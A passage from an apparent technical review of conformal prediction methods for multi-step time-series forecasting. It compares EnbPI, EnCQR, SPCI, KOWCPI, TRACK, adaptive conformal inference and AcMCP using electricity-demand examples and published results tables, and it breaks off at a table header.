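A model of a random walk that has the date as an input can draw a line between the values on either side of a gap. If one hour is missing, the error of the filled-in value has a standard deviation 0.71 times that of a one-hour forecast. If a block of 24 hours is missing, the average squared error across the block is 4.3 times the variance of a single shock, compared with 12.5 times when the same 24 hours are forecast from the hour before. The typical out-of-bag error is therefore about 59% of the typical forecast error, a larger discrepancy than for a single missing hour. A model whose only inputs are recent values is much less affected, because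 it has no date to interpolate on.

Neighbouring forecast origins affect long-horizon ensembles more than one-hour ensembles, because long-horizon errors overlap. In the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$, ten-hour errors from neighbouring origins have a correlation of 0.87, so a sample that leaves out one origin but keeps the next still contains most of the same error. Blocks therefore need to be several times longer than the horizon, which means at least several days for day-ahead forecasts.

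If outcomes keep arriving, the problem fades as new errors replace old ones in the pool. But a pool holding a year of hourly errors takes a year to replace fully, and without new outcomes the intervals stay too narrow. A forecaster can check for the problem by holding the last few weeks out of training and comparing the errors there with the out-of-bag residuals at the same horizon. If the held-out errors are clearly larger, rolling-origin errors are a safer starting pool.

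### What current software does

None of the three packages below widens EnbPI's intervals with the horizon on its own.

MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, implements EnbPI in its TimeSeriesRegressor class. The class handles series with a single output and has no horizon setting. To forecast 24 future hours, the user supplies 24 rows of inputs, and all the intervals use the same pool of errors. The user decides whether the forecasts are iterated, direct or based on known inputs. An update function replaces the oldest errors in the pool with new ones, and the user chooses which inputs to pass to it. Older versions of the class had a different name and called the update function partial_fit, so older tutorials may not run.

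The tsbootstrap package handles EnbPI and multi-step forecasting separately. According to its *Uncertainty quantification guide*, the EnbPI class accepts bootstraps that draw rows or blocks of rows. It rejects bootstraps that generate artificial records from a fitted model, because those records leave no rows out. A forecaster can use blocks of any length without changing the algorithm. With the sliding-window option, the intervals for new rows all use the last available window of errors, so they don't widen for rows further ahead.

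tsbootstrap has a separate function that simulates future paths to produce intervals over a horizon. These intervals widen as the horizon grows, but the function supports only autoregressions. A user with a random forest has to build a training set for each horizon and fit EnbPI to each.

A third package, AWS Fortuna, has a worked example called *Time series regression with EnbPI, a conformal prediction method*, which forecasts demand for rental bikes. Without feedback, all 100 test intervals have the same width, about 53% of the highest demand in the sample. With feedback after every outcome, the width changes as the pool does. The 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes without feedback and 98% with it, although the accompanying text gives about 80% and 83%. Neither pair of figures is much evidence of how EnbPI performs on time series, because the example first draws 500 rows at random from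 the data. This puts the hours in random order, which makes the rows close to exchangeable and removes the difficulty EnbPI was designed to handle.

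## Predicting the size of the next error instead of pooling past ones (from 2022)

EnbPI sets its interval widths from one pool of past errors, so calm and turbulent hours get the same width. When turbulence comes in spells, the widths slowly adjust as new errors replace old ones. But they never adjust to an error spread that changes with the time of day, because the pool always holds errors from both night and day.

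Since 2022, several methods have predicted the quantiles of the next error instead of computing them from a pool of past errors. These predictions can use the inputs, such as the hour or the weather, or the latest errors.

### Training the ensemble on quantiles

Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022), in *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, train each model in their ensemble to use the inputs to predict a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. For the 95% quantile, the training loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction. Learning the 5% and 95% quantiles together amounts to minimising the interval score on the training data.

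A flexible model's limits can fit the training data too closely, so the method, EnCQR for short, corrects them with errors on data the models haven't seen:

1. Cut the record into $B$ consecutive blocks that don't overlap, and train one quantile model on each.
2. For each row, average the lower limits from the models trained on the other blocks, and do the same for the upper limits.
3. Record two errors for the row, the lower limit minus the outcome and the outcome minus the upper limit. Each is positive if the outcome fell outside on that side.
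4. Find a high quantile of each list of errors. For a new hour, average the limits from all $B$ models, subtract the first quantile from the lower limit and add the second to the upper one.
5. When $s$ new outcomes have arrived, replace the $s$ oldest errors in each list.

Suppose the averaged limits are 20 and 22 gigawatts for 3 a.m. and 28 and 34 for 6 p.m. If the corrections are 0.5 for the lower limit and 0.8 for the upper, the intervals become 19.5 to 22.8 and 27.5 to 34.8. The corrections are the same at both hours, but the predicted limits make the evening interval more than twice as wide. If the predicted limits are too far apart, the corrections are negative and narrow the interval.

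Jensen and colleagues' algorithm doesn't resample, although they call the method a bootstrap ensemble. Using separate blocks limits information leakage between neighbouring hours, but each of the three models is trained on only a third of the record.

The published algorithm takes the $1-\alpha$ quantile in step 4. For a 90% interval, that would leave 10% of errors beyond each limit, so coverage should be about 80%. Anyone coding the method from the paper should use the 95% quantile on each side. The reported coverage is still close to 90%, so the software may already use the 95% quantile, or the errors in the lists may be larger than those in the test period.

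The main experiment covered 11 series of electricity use, solar and wind power, and temperature. The table shows coverage against a 90% target for some of them, with recurrent neural networks as the models. Interval widths, in brackets, are fractions of the range of the data.

| Series | EnCQR | EnbPI |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, Texas | 90.0% (0.35) | 91.0% (0.63) |
| Industrial electricity user, Norway | 90.0% (0.30) | 92.7% (0.49) |
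| Temperature, Germany | 94.2% (0.27) | 94.0% (0.34) |
| Electricity customer 250, Portugal | 88.4% (0.21) | 88.0% (0.22) |
| Wind farm, Texas | 91.5% (0.86) | 90.1% (0.97) |

EnCQR improves on EnbPI most for solar power, partly because the spread there depends heavily on the hour. EnbPI's intervals are also symmetric, although clouds can cut midday output by far more than a clear sky can raise it. The two methods are nearly equal on Customer 250, the series with the steadiest spread. Across all 11 series and three kinds of model, EnCQR's intervals were narrower in 28 of 33 cases.

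The comparison is somewhat unfair to EnbPI, which also had only three models, although Xu and Xie recommend 20 to 50. With three bootstrap samples, about a quarter of the rows appear in all three and have no out-of-bag error. Jensen and colleagues also tuned the quantile levels that EnCQR's networks learned.

Before the correction, the ensemble's 90% intervals covered only 72% of outcomes for solar power, 55% for the Norwegian industrial user and 52% for one Portuguese customer. After it, they covered 90% in all three cases.

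For most series, the networks read a week of hourly data and produced limits for the next 24 hours in one pass, so they could learn that the spread grows with the horizon. But the correction pools the errors from all 24 horizons. If the limits were about right at one hour and too narrow at 24, the corrected intervals would be too wide at short horizons and still too narrow at long ones. The published coverage is an average over the whole forecast, so it would not show this.

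### Predicting the next residual from the latest ones

Xu and Xie (2022), in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, use recent errors to predict the size of the next one. Suppose the operator's errors follow the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$ and shocks of standard deviation 1. If the last error was zero, a 90% interval built from a large pool of past errors will almost always contain the next error. If the last error was 4, the next error is centred on 3.6, and the same interval contains it only 57% of the time.

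Their method, SPCI, learns this relationship from the residuals:

1. Fit any forecasting model and collect its residuals with their signs. In the experiments these are EnbPI's out-of-bag residuals.
2. Build a training set in which each row has $w$ consecutive residuals as inputs and the next residual as the outcome.
3. Train a quantile regression forest on these rows and give it the latest $w$ residuals.
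4. Among the pairs of predicted quantiles that are $1-\alpha$ apart, add the closest pair to the forecast.
5. When the outcome arrives, add its error, drop the oldest and refit the forest.

The forest weights past residuals. Each tree sorts the rows into groups by tests such as whether the last residual was above 2. The latest residuals fall into one group in each tree, and the outcomes in those groups get the weight. If all past residuals had equal weight, SPCI would differ from EnbPI only in how it picks its pair of quantiles.

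Xu and Xie prove that coverage given the recent residuals approaches the target as the record grows. They assume that dependence between residuals fades and that the same recent residuals always imply the same distribution for the next one. Unlike EnbPI's theorem, theirs doesn't need an accurate forecasting model, but it gives no figure for the coverage at a particular record length.

In the main experiment, they trained on the first 80% of each of three series and made one-step-ahead 90% intervals for the rest. The table gives coverage, with average width in brackets.

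| Series | SPCI | EnbPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, every 15 minutes | 95% (2.65) | 93% (6.38) |
| Electricity transfers, every 30 minutes | 93% (0.22) | 91% (0.32) |
| Solar radiation, every 30 minutes | 91% (47.6) | 88% (49.0) |

The largest gain is the least certain, because the wind record lasts one week and its test period has only about 134 observations.

Some of SPCI's advantage probably comes from compensating for a poor forecasting model. In one simulation with a random forest as the forecaster, the average width was 11.2 for SPCI and 25.2 for EnbPI. With the true model, the intervals would have to be only about 4.1 wide if built from pooled errors, or 3.3 if conditioned on the last error. So most of the width under either method comes from the forecaster's mistakes, which SPCI could partly predict.

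### SPCI beyond one step

For forecasts several steps ahead, Xu and Xie train a separate bootstrap ensemble of direct models for each horizon. They compute out-of-bag residuals only at every $H$th origin, because in deployment outcomes arrive in batches every $H$ steps. After each batch, they refit one quantile forest per horizon and issue the next $H$ intervals together.

A 24-hour forecast therefore takes 24 ensembles and 24 forests. A year of hourly data contains only 365 daily origins, so each forest would have at most 365 errors at its own horizon. The published algorithm is unclear about how it arranges errors from different horizons, so the forest for hour 24 may also learn from errors at other horizons.

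The evidence is one figure for the wind series, in which SPCI's intervals are much narrower than EnbPI's and widen with the horizon on average. EnbPI's four-step intervals are sometimes narrower than its one-step ones. Xu and Xie don't tabulate coverage by horizon for this test.

Recent errors also become less useful further ahead. In the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$, the correct interval given the error at midnight is narrower than one from pooled errors by 56% for 1 a.m., 19% for 5 a.m., 6% for 10 a.m. and 0.3% for the following midnight. But a known difference between day and night is as useful 24 hours ahead as one hour ahead. For day-ahead forecasts, predicting the spread from inputs therefore looks more promising than predicting it from the last few errors, unless turbulence lasts for days.

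### Weighting past errors by similarity

*Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024) sets the weights with a formula instead of indirectly through a forest. Its method, KOWCPI, starts from the same rows as SPCI. It weights each past residual by how closely the $w$ residuals before it match the latest $w$. The weight falls as the difference grows and reaches zero beyond a chosen distance called the bandwidth. The weighted quantiles of the past residuals then give the interval.

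Weighting past cases only by similarity can mislead when the latest error is unusual. After an error of 3, most of the similar cases in the record may follow errors between 2 and 3, because larger ones are rare. Their outcomes would then understate the likely size of the next error. KOWCPI therefore adjusts the weights so that the weighted average of the most recent residuals in the similar cases equals the current residual.

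Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three series, again one step ahead with a 90% target:

| Method | Electricity | Wind speed | Solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOWCPI | 90% (0.22) | 91% (2.41) | 90% (48.8) |
| Kernel weights without the adjustment | 89% (0.31) | 95% (3.58) | 41% (20.1) |
| SPCI | 90% (0.29) | 94% (2.61) | 92% (84.2) |
| EnbPI | 93% (0.36) | 92% (5.25) | 87% (106.0) |

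(The solar widths differ from Xu and Xie's because this series is hourly and measures total rather than diffuse radiation.)

KOWCPI has the narrowest intervals among the methods that reach 90% coverage. The unadjusted version reaches only 41%, so weights that look reasonable can fail badly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that KOWCPI adapts so quickly that its coverage sometimes fails briefly, and they describe it only for one-step forecasts.

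TRACK, from He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, compares inputs instead of recent errors. Its one-step version doesn't need an ensemble:

1. At each past origin, fit the model to the latest $L$ observations, forecast the next value and record the error.
2. Weight each error by how close its inputs were to those of the hour to be forecast.
3. Add the weighted 5% and 95% quantiles to the new forecast.

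The errors come from a rolling-origin evaluation, as in Williams and Goodman's method, but the weighting is new. A variant, TRACK-Abs, weights absolute errors and gives symmetric intervals.

He and Yang simulated a series whose spread depends on two inputs. EnbPI covered 89.8% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% where both inputs were low and the noise was small, and 70.5% where both were high. TRACK also covered 89.8% overall, with 89.9% and 89.3% in those two regions, and its intervals were 7% narrower than EnbPI's. SPCI covered 97.5% and 64.8% in the same regions. The inputs were independent from one step to the next, so recent errors could not help predict the next spread.

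They also forecast hourly output at the Texas wind farm that Xu and Xie had used to test EnbPI. They split the test period into four regions according to the inputs:

| Method | Overall coverage | Lowest region | Highest region | Average width (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnbPI | 91.1% | 72.8% | 93.9% | 64.5 |
| SPCI | 74.6% | 58.2% | 77.3% | 41.0 |
| TRACK | 89.4% | 81.4% | 90.7% | 62.5 |
| TRACK-Abs | 90.7% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 65.0 |

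TRACK-Abs has nearly equal coverage across all four regions, with intervals about as wide as EnbPI's. The test favours both TRACK versions, though, because the regions use the same inputs as the weights. For longer horizons, He and Yang build one joint prediction region for the whole path instead of separate intervals.

### What the second model costs

SPCI's 74.6% coverage is far below the 95% it achieved on Xu and Xie's wind series. It covered 73.8% of outcomes on bicycle rentals in He and Yang's tests and had the lowest coverage in Sabashvili's sales benchmark. Even in a simulation with independent normal noise of constant variance, where recent errors don't help predict the next one, SPCI covered 86.0% of outcomes and EnbPI covered 90.0%.

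He and Yang don't explain the shortfall, but small effective samples probably contribute. If 20 past residuals share all the weight equally, a 90% interval runs from the smallest to the 18th smallest, or between two others about as far apart in rank. A new error falls inside with a probability of only 81% to 86%, and choosing the shortest such interval lowers that further. With a pool as large as EnbPI's, this loss is negligible. EnCQR is less affected because it corrects its predicted limits with errors from a large list.

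The amount of data needed rises quickly with the number of recent residuals or inputs compared. In the main terms of Lee and colleagues' bound, halving the coverage error takes about six times as many residuals if the method compares one recent residual, and 128 times as many if it compares ten. TRACK has the same problem with inputs. If cases count as similar when they are within a fifth of the range of each input, 5,000 evenly spread errors include about 1,000 similar cases with one input, 200 with two and fewer than two with five. He and Yang therefore advise weighting by a few important inputs, which requires the forecaster to know which ones matter. They used one or two in their tests.

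A change in the process can also make the second model wrong. Xu and Xie tested SPCI on simulated data with changing coefficients, and its 90% intervals covered 89% of outcomes when the coefficients drifted and 87% when they jumped. The residuals were nearly independent but their distribution changed, so recent ones were a poor guide to the next. Raising the targets to 91% and 92.5% restored coverage to 90%, but a forecaster wouldn't know the right adjustment in advance. TRACK's theory assumes a stationary series, and its weights don't depend on an error's age. If a wind farm doubled its capacity, errors from before the expansion would count as much as new ones made in similar weather.

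## Calibrating each horizon separately as outcomes arrive (from 2021)

Since 2021, several methods have adjusted prediction intervals for changes in the process, such as the expansion of a wind farm, without modelling those changes. They check how often recent intervals missed the outcome, then widen or narrow the next ones. For forecasts several steps ahead, they keep a separate record for each horizon, because errors at longer horizons are larger and are observed later.

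### One column of errors for each horizon

Suppose the grid operator forecasts demand for the next three hours, and does so again every hour. At 6 a.m. the record of errors, in gigawatts, looks like this, with a dash where the outcome is still in the future:

| Forecast made at | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 a.m. | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
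| 3 a.m. | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| 4 a.m. | −1.2 | −1.8 | – |
| 5 a.m. | −0.7 | – | – |
| 6 a.m. | – | – | – |

Each row holds the errors from one forecast origin, and each column holds the errors at one horizon. The 6 a.m. outcome has just filled in three cells on a diagonal (−0.7, −1.8 and −2.1), because three earlier forecasts were for that hour. The operator won't know the error of the three-hour forecast made at 4 a.m. until 7 a.m. In general, the newest $h$-step error comes from a forecast made $h$ steps ago, so the columns for longer horizons are shorter and end with older forecasts.

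Multi-step split conformal prediction (MSCP) takes its quantiles from one column of errors at a time. The version that Wang and Hyndman describe follows Williams and Goodman's 1971 method, except that the fitting window and the column of $n$ errors both keep a constant length, dropping the oldest entry when a new one arrives. For a 90% interval, the method takes the error in position $\lceil 0.95(n+1)\rceil$ counting up from the smallest, and the one in the same position counting down from the largest. With 300 errors, these are the 15th largest and the 15th smallest, the same two values that Williams and Goodman's method uses. With fewer than 19 errors in a column, both limits are infinite.

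MSCP uses the same calculation as split conformal prediction but doesn't have its guarantee, because the errors in a column are not exchangeable. It also doesn't adjust for misses, so if conditions change, the interval widens only as larger errors enter the column.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a reaction to misses. Their method changes the miss rate it uses to look up the quantile. After each outcome, it applies the rule

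$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the working miss rate (the level, for short), $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A lower level means a higher quantile and a wider interval.

Suppose the operator's past one-hour errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, the target is 90% coverage and $\gamma=0.05$. Three hours might go like this:

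| Hour | Level | Interval | Error | Result | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 0.100 | ±1.64 | 2.0 | miss | $0.100+0.05\times(0.1-1)=0.055$ |
| 2 a.m. | 0.055 | ±1.92 | −2.3 | miss | $0.055-0.045=0.010$ |
| 3 a.m. | 0.010 | ±2.58 | 0.4 | hit | $0.010+0.05\times0.1=0.015$ |

The 4 a.m. interval is ±2.43. A miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so the level stays the same on average only if there are nine hits for every miss.

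If 3 a.m. had been a miss too, the level would have fallen to −0.035. No quantile corresponds to a negative miss rate, so the method then issues an infinite interval. That interval can't miss, which pushes the level back up. Levels above 1 work the other way, since an empty interval always misses. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since the level is its starting value plus $\gamma$ times the running sum of $\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t$, that sum can't grow without limit. For a starting level $\alpha_1$, this gives

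$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks, because its proof uses only arithmetic and no probability. But it is loose for short records. With Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005 and a 90% target, the bound equals $181/T$, so the operator would need 18,100 hourly forecasts, about two years' worth, to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. A step size of 0.05 cuts this to 1,900 forecasts, but the interval widths then jump around as they do in the table.

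Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and presented results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed. For these four, the coverage of the adaptive intervals over rolling two-year periods stayed within the range expected by chance if each interval had a 10% probability of missing, while the coverage of the fixed-level intervals went outside it. The fixed-level intervals for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, failed to cover its volatility during the 2008 financial crisis.

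### What a delay does to the correction

For a forecast $h$ steps ahead, the operator has to wait for the outcome before correcting anything. The multi-step rule keeps one level per horizon and updates it with the latest result at that horizon:

$$\alpha_{t+h|t}=\alpha_{t+h-1|t-1}+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_{t|t-h}).$$

The delay can make the correction overshoot. Suppose an operator forecasts demand 24 hours ahead, every hour, and demand suddenly jumps and stays high. The forecasts for the next 24 hours are already out, and all of them miss. With $\gamma=0.05$, the level for that horizon drops below zero at the third miss and reaches −0.98 after all 24. Each later hit raises it by only 0.005, so the intervals are infinite for about nine days. With $\gamma=0.005$, the level falls only to −0.008 and is back above zero in less than a day.

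Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, suggests larger step sizes for longer horizons because forecasts further ahead may need to adapt more. The overshoot is a reason to use smaller ones instead. In his example, which forecasts electricity demand up to five hours ahead, raising the step size from 0.005 for the first hour to 0.013 for the fifth brought the miss rates slightly closer to their targets, but the levels for the fourth and fifth hours swung widely.

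The same example shows the benefit of setting a separate target miss rate for each horizon. With a 10% target at every horizon, the average interval was 3.2 times as wide at the fifth hour as at the first. Raising the fifth-hour target to 30% cut the interval's width there by about 40%, and the actual miss rate was 29.5%. A user who needs a tight range for planning and can tolerate misses far ahead might prefer the narrower interval.

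Sources disagree about whether the multi-step version has a guarantee. Hallberg Szabadváry argues that it inherits the one-step bound. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026), which describes the R package of that name, lists it as having no established long-run guarantee. The one-step proof breaks down because up to $h-1$ misses from older intervals can still arrive after the level has gone below zero. But the same reasoning keeps the level between $-h\gamma$ and $1+h\gamma$, so the long-run miss rate should still converge to the target, with $h\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$ in the bound. For 24 hours ahead and $\gamma=0.005$, the bound would be $204/n$ instead of $181/n$ after $n$ forecasts with known outcomes. The bound depends on issuing the infinite intervals, which practical versions often replace with finite ones.

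### Conformal PID control

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the width of the interval directly instead of the miss rate behind it. They borrow the design of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use to hold a furnace at a set temperature, for example. Wang and Hyndman extended it to several horizons. For each horizon and each side of the interval, the distance from the forecast to the limit is the sum of three terms:

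$$q_{t+h|t}=q^{P}_{t+h|t}+r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=h+1}^{t}\big(\mathrm{err}_{i|i-h}-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big)\right)+\hat s_{t+h|t}.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is 1 if the outcome fell beyond the limit on that side, which should happen with probability $\alpha/2$.

The proportional term, $q^P$, rises by $\eta(1-\alpha/2)$ after a miss and falls by $\eta\alpha/2$ after a hit. The learning rate $\eta$ is usually a tenth of the largest recent error. If that error was 3 gigawatts and the target coverage is 90%, a miss moves the limit out by 0.285 gigawatts and a hit moves it in by 0.015. Adaptive conformal inference is a special case that applies the same update to the rank of the error instead of its size.

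Adjusting the interval's size directly avoids infinite intervals. On Amazon's daily share price, Angelopoulos and colleagues raised the step sizes of adaptive conformal inference and of the proportional term alone until coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. Adaptive conformal inference frequently issued infinite intervals to achieve this, while the proportional term needed much milder corrections.

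The integral term corrects for the total number of misses so far. Let $x$ be the number of misses beyond what the target allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues use

$$r_t(x)=K_I\tan\!\left(\frac{x\log t}{t\,C_{\mathrm{sat}}}\right),$$

which becomes infinite once the expression in brackets reaches $\pi/2$. The constant $K_I$ sets the size of the correction, and $C_{\mathrm{sat}}$ sets how many extra misses the method tolerates. At $t=200$, with $K_I=1$ gigawatt and $C_{\mathrm{sat}}=0.1$, two extra misses add 0.6 gigawatts to the limit, four add 1.8, and six make it infinite. With $C_{\mathrm{sat}}=1$, six extra misses add only 0.16.

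The derivative term, $\hat s$, is a forecast of the next error from a second model, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call a scorecaster. It can help if the forecasting model's errors are predictable. They applied the method to 80% intervals for weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, four weeks ahead, starting from the ensemble forecast that US health authorities used. In the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's intervals missed in eight weeks out of ten, and the corrected intervals missed in three. The scorecaster had data from all 50 states, most of which had their waves at about the same time, so it could learn from errors in other states.

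When the errors have no such pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a standard scorecaster made coverage and widths more volatile in some of their share-price tests.

The best constants also depend on the situation, so *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) proposes running several controllers with different settings and combining them dynamically. Zaffran and colleagues earlier did much the same for the step size of adaptive conformal inference.

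### AcMCP

Wang and Hyndman's own method, autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP), keeps the proportional and integral terms and replaces the scorecaster. Even perfect $h$-step forecasts have errors that are correlated up to $h-1$ steps apart, and the new scorecaster follows that structure. It averages two predictions of the next $h$-step error:

- a moving-average model of order $h-1$, fitted to the $h$-step errors known so far;
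- a regression of the $h$-step error on the errors at shorter horizons from the same origin. Those errors are still unknown at the time, so the method uses its own predictions of them.

The method adds the predicted error to the distance on the upper side and subtracts it from the distance on the lower side, so both limits move in the same direction and the interval shifts without widening.

This term probably doesn't exploit the correlation. The last known $h$-step error is too old to share any shocks with the one being predicted, so the moving-average model just predicts its own mean. The predictions at shorter horizons are close to averages for the same reason, so the regression that uses them also gives roughly an average. The term is therefore close to the average past error at that horizon, which makes it a correction for bias. That would explain why, in Wang and Hyndman's first simulation,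 the intervals with and without the term mostly overlapped.

Correcting bias can still make intervals narrower. Lade, Krishna J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, trained a regression once and then raised the level of the series by 5, which left the forecasts about 4 units too low on average. Adaptive conformal inference with symmetric intervals kept its 90% coverage by widening both sides to an average total width of 8.67, although a correctly centred interval would have needed a width of only 3.43. Shifting the interval by a running average of recent errors, calculated separately for each horizon, reduced the width to 5.50.

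On three real series with no known shift, though, the correction made the interval score 6% to 15% worse. A running average of errors is an estimate, so it adds noise when there is no lasting bias to remove. Lade and colleagues apply the correction only when the average exceeds a threshold, but that evidently didn't prevent the worse scores.

### The long-run guarantee and its delay term

For the multi-step PID method and AcMCP, Wang and Hyndman prove that after $T$ time steps, the miss rate on each side differs from its target by at most

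$$\frac{c\,g(T-h)+h}{T-h},$$

where $c\,g(T-h)$ is the number of extra misses at which the integral term becomes infinite. The proof assumes that the errors and the other two terms are finite, but it needs no stationarity, no exchangeability and no accurate scorecaster.

The $h$ in the numerator comes from the delay in observing outcomes. Once the number of extra misses reaches the threshold, every new interval has an infinite limit on that side and can't miss there. But the outcomes of up to $h$ earlier forecasts are still unknown, and all of those forecasts may miss. At $T=200$, this delay term, $h/(T-h)$, is $1/199=0.005$ for one step ahead and $12/188=0.064$ for 12 steps ahead.

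With the tangent function and $C_{\mathrm{sat}}=0.1$, the threshold adds about 0.03 to this at $T=200$. The bounds double because an interval has two sides. The guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval is therefore about 83% one step ahead and 71% twelve steps ahead. The delay term falls quickly as the record grows, but the threshold's contribution shrinks only with the logarithm of $T$, so going from 200 steps to 20,000 cuts it by less than half.

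These are worst cases, and average coverage in the tests is much closer to the target. But the guarantee applies only to average coverage over the whole record. Wang and Hyndman stress that it doesn't ensure 90% coverage in any particular month, on days of extreme demand, or at all horizons at once.

### Two tests of AcMCP

Wang and Hyndman first simulated 5,000 values from $y_t=0.8y_{t-1}-0.5y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, with shocks of standard deviation 1. They fitted models of the correct form to rolling windows of 500 values, calibrated on the next 500, and forecast up to three steps ahead. AcMCP's intervals covered 90.0%, 89.9% and 90.0% of outcomes at one, two and three steps ahead. Coverage stayed close to 90% over every run of 500 forecasts for AcMCP and the PID method, but varied further from 90% for MSCP, SPCI and the formula-based intervals. AcMCP's intervals were also narrower than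 the PID method's.

Wang and Hyndman count AcMCP's steady coverage in its favour, but the coverage of perfect intervals would vary more. If each interval misses with a probability of exactly 10%, independently of the others, coverage over 500 forecasts has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so values of 88% or 92% are common. AcMCP's one-step coverage stayed between 89.4% and 90.8% because the method widens its intervals after misses and narrows them after hits, whether or not the uncertainty has changed.

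AcMCP's 90% intervals had average widths of 3.55, 4.68 and 4.86 at the three horizons, 8%, 11% and 15% more than the exact intervals for this model (3.29, 4.21 and 4.24). Since the process never changes and the model is right, the simulation can show only the width that adaptation adds, not its benefits.

The second test used real data, the daily electricity demand of the Australian state of Victoria from 2012 to 2014. The model forecast demand up to seven days ahead from the temperature and whether each day was a working day. Training used two years of data and calibration used 100 days, which left about 260 days for the test. Conditions seem to have changed during the test period. MSCP and adaptive conformal inference covered too few outcomes at all horizons in many of the 100-day windows after September 2014. SPCI's intervals were narrower and covered far too few outcomes. The model's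 own formula gave intervals much wider than necessary up to four days ahead.

AcMCP largely avoided the shortfall after September. Its intervals were narrower than the PID method's at every horizon, by 19% at three days and 22% at seven. Much of this gain may come from avoiding the noise added by the PID method's general-purpose scorecaster.

Because adaptive conformal inference had run with a small step size of 0.005, Wang and Hyndman repeated the comparison with a step size that made its one-day coverage as steady as AcMCP's. They chose the new step size using the test data, which favours adaptive conformal inference.

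| Days ahead | Coverage, AcMCP | Coverage, adaptive conformal | Lowest 100-day coverage, AcMCP | Lowest 100-day coverage, adaptive conformal | Mean width, AcMCP | Mean width, adaptive conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 90.3% | 85% | 86% | 24.4 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 88% | 86% | 40.7 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | 91% | 87% | 55.6 | 64.0 |
| 7 | 89.8% | 90.2% | 87% | 85% | 47.5 | 50.8 |

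With the larger step size, most of AcMCP's advantage disappeared. But adaptive conformal inference often produced infinite limits, which Wang and Hyndman replaced with the largest past error. Across all their data sets, they did this for 12% to 89% of its intervals, depending on the horizon. The median width of its intervals was smaller than AcMCP's at most horizons, but a few very wide intervals raised the average.

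The model received the actual temperatures for the days ahead, which an operator would not have when forecasting. In a separate simulation, Wang and Hyndman replaced the true future value of an input with a forecast. AcMCP kept its coverage close to 90%, because each horizon's column of errors included the extra errors from forecasting the input. Its three-step intervals became 8% wider when the input was steady and 97% wider when it was volatile.

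The difference between the methods is larger at long horizons when there is little data. Wang and Hyndman also forecast monthly spending on eating out in Victoria, up to 12 months ahead, using five years of errors for calibration. MSCP's coverage was too low for forecasts eight or more months ahead. At 12 months, the retuned adaptive conformal inference covered 85.5% of outcomes and AcMCP 91.6%, but AcMCP's median interval was 64% wider.

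### A benchmark on 3,000 sales series

These comparisons come from AcMCP's developers. Sabashvili's January 2026 benchmark is independent and larger, covering more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries, including fashion, restaurants and electronics. It used automatically selected ARIMA models to forecast 12 months with 90% intervals.

MSCP, adaptive conformal inference, AcMCP, the standard ARIMA formula and a method that pools errors across many series all reached 90% coverage. EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal intervals built into StatsForecast, a popular Python forecasting library, did not. The StatsForecast intervals also use errors from past origins, so using such errors does not by itself ensure 90% coverage.

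MSCP, the ARIMA formula and adaptive conformal inference had better interval scores than AcMCP, and at first the three did not differ significantly. After Sabashvili added more series, MSCP ranked first, the formula second and adaptive conformal inference third. The formula did better than Gardner's results would suggest. The scores were ranks, so they don't show how much narrower MSCP's intervals were.

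The benchmark used only ARIMA models, which put EnbPI at a particular disadvantage because stable models gain little from bagging. All methods ran with default settings, and the default step sizes may not have suited adaptive conformal inference or AcMCP on these series. Sabashvili averaged the results over the 12 months, which can hide poor coverage in the last months.

The description of EnbPI and SPCI covers only one-step intervals. If the benchmark used the same one-step errors for all 12 months, that alone could explain EnbPI's shortfall. The result is therefore stronger evidence for measuring errors separately at each horizon than it is against bootstrap ensembles.

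### Electricity prices an hour ahead

Wang and Girolimetto did report results by horizon. Australia's electricity market operator publishes price forecasts for the next hour without prediction intervals, and they calibrated 90% intervals for these forecasts at 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead. The table gives their results for New South Wales in April 2026, based on about 2,400 intervals per horizon. Lower scores are better.

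| Method | Coverage, all horizons | Interval score, 15 minutes | Interval score, 60 minutes | Interval score, all horizons |
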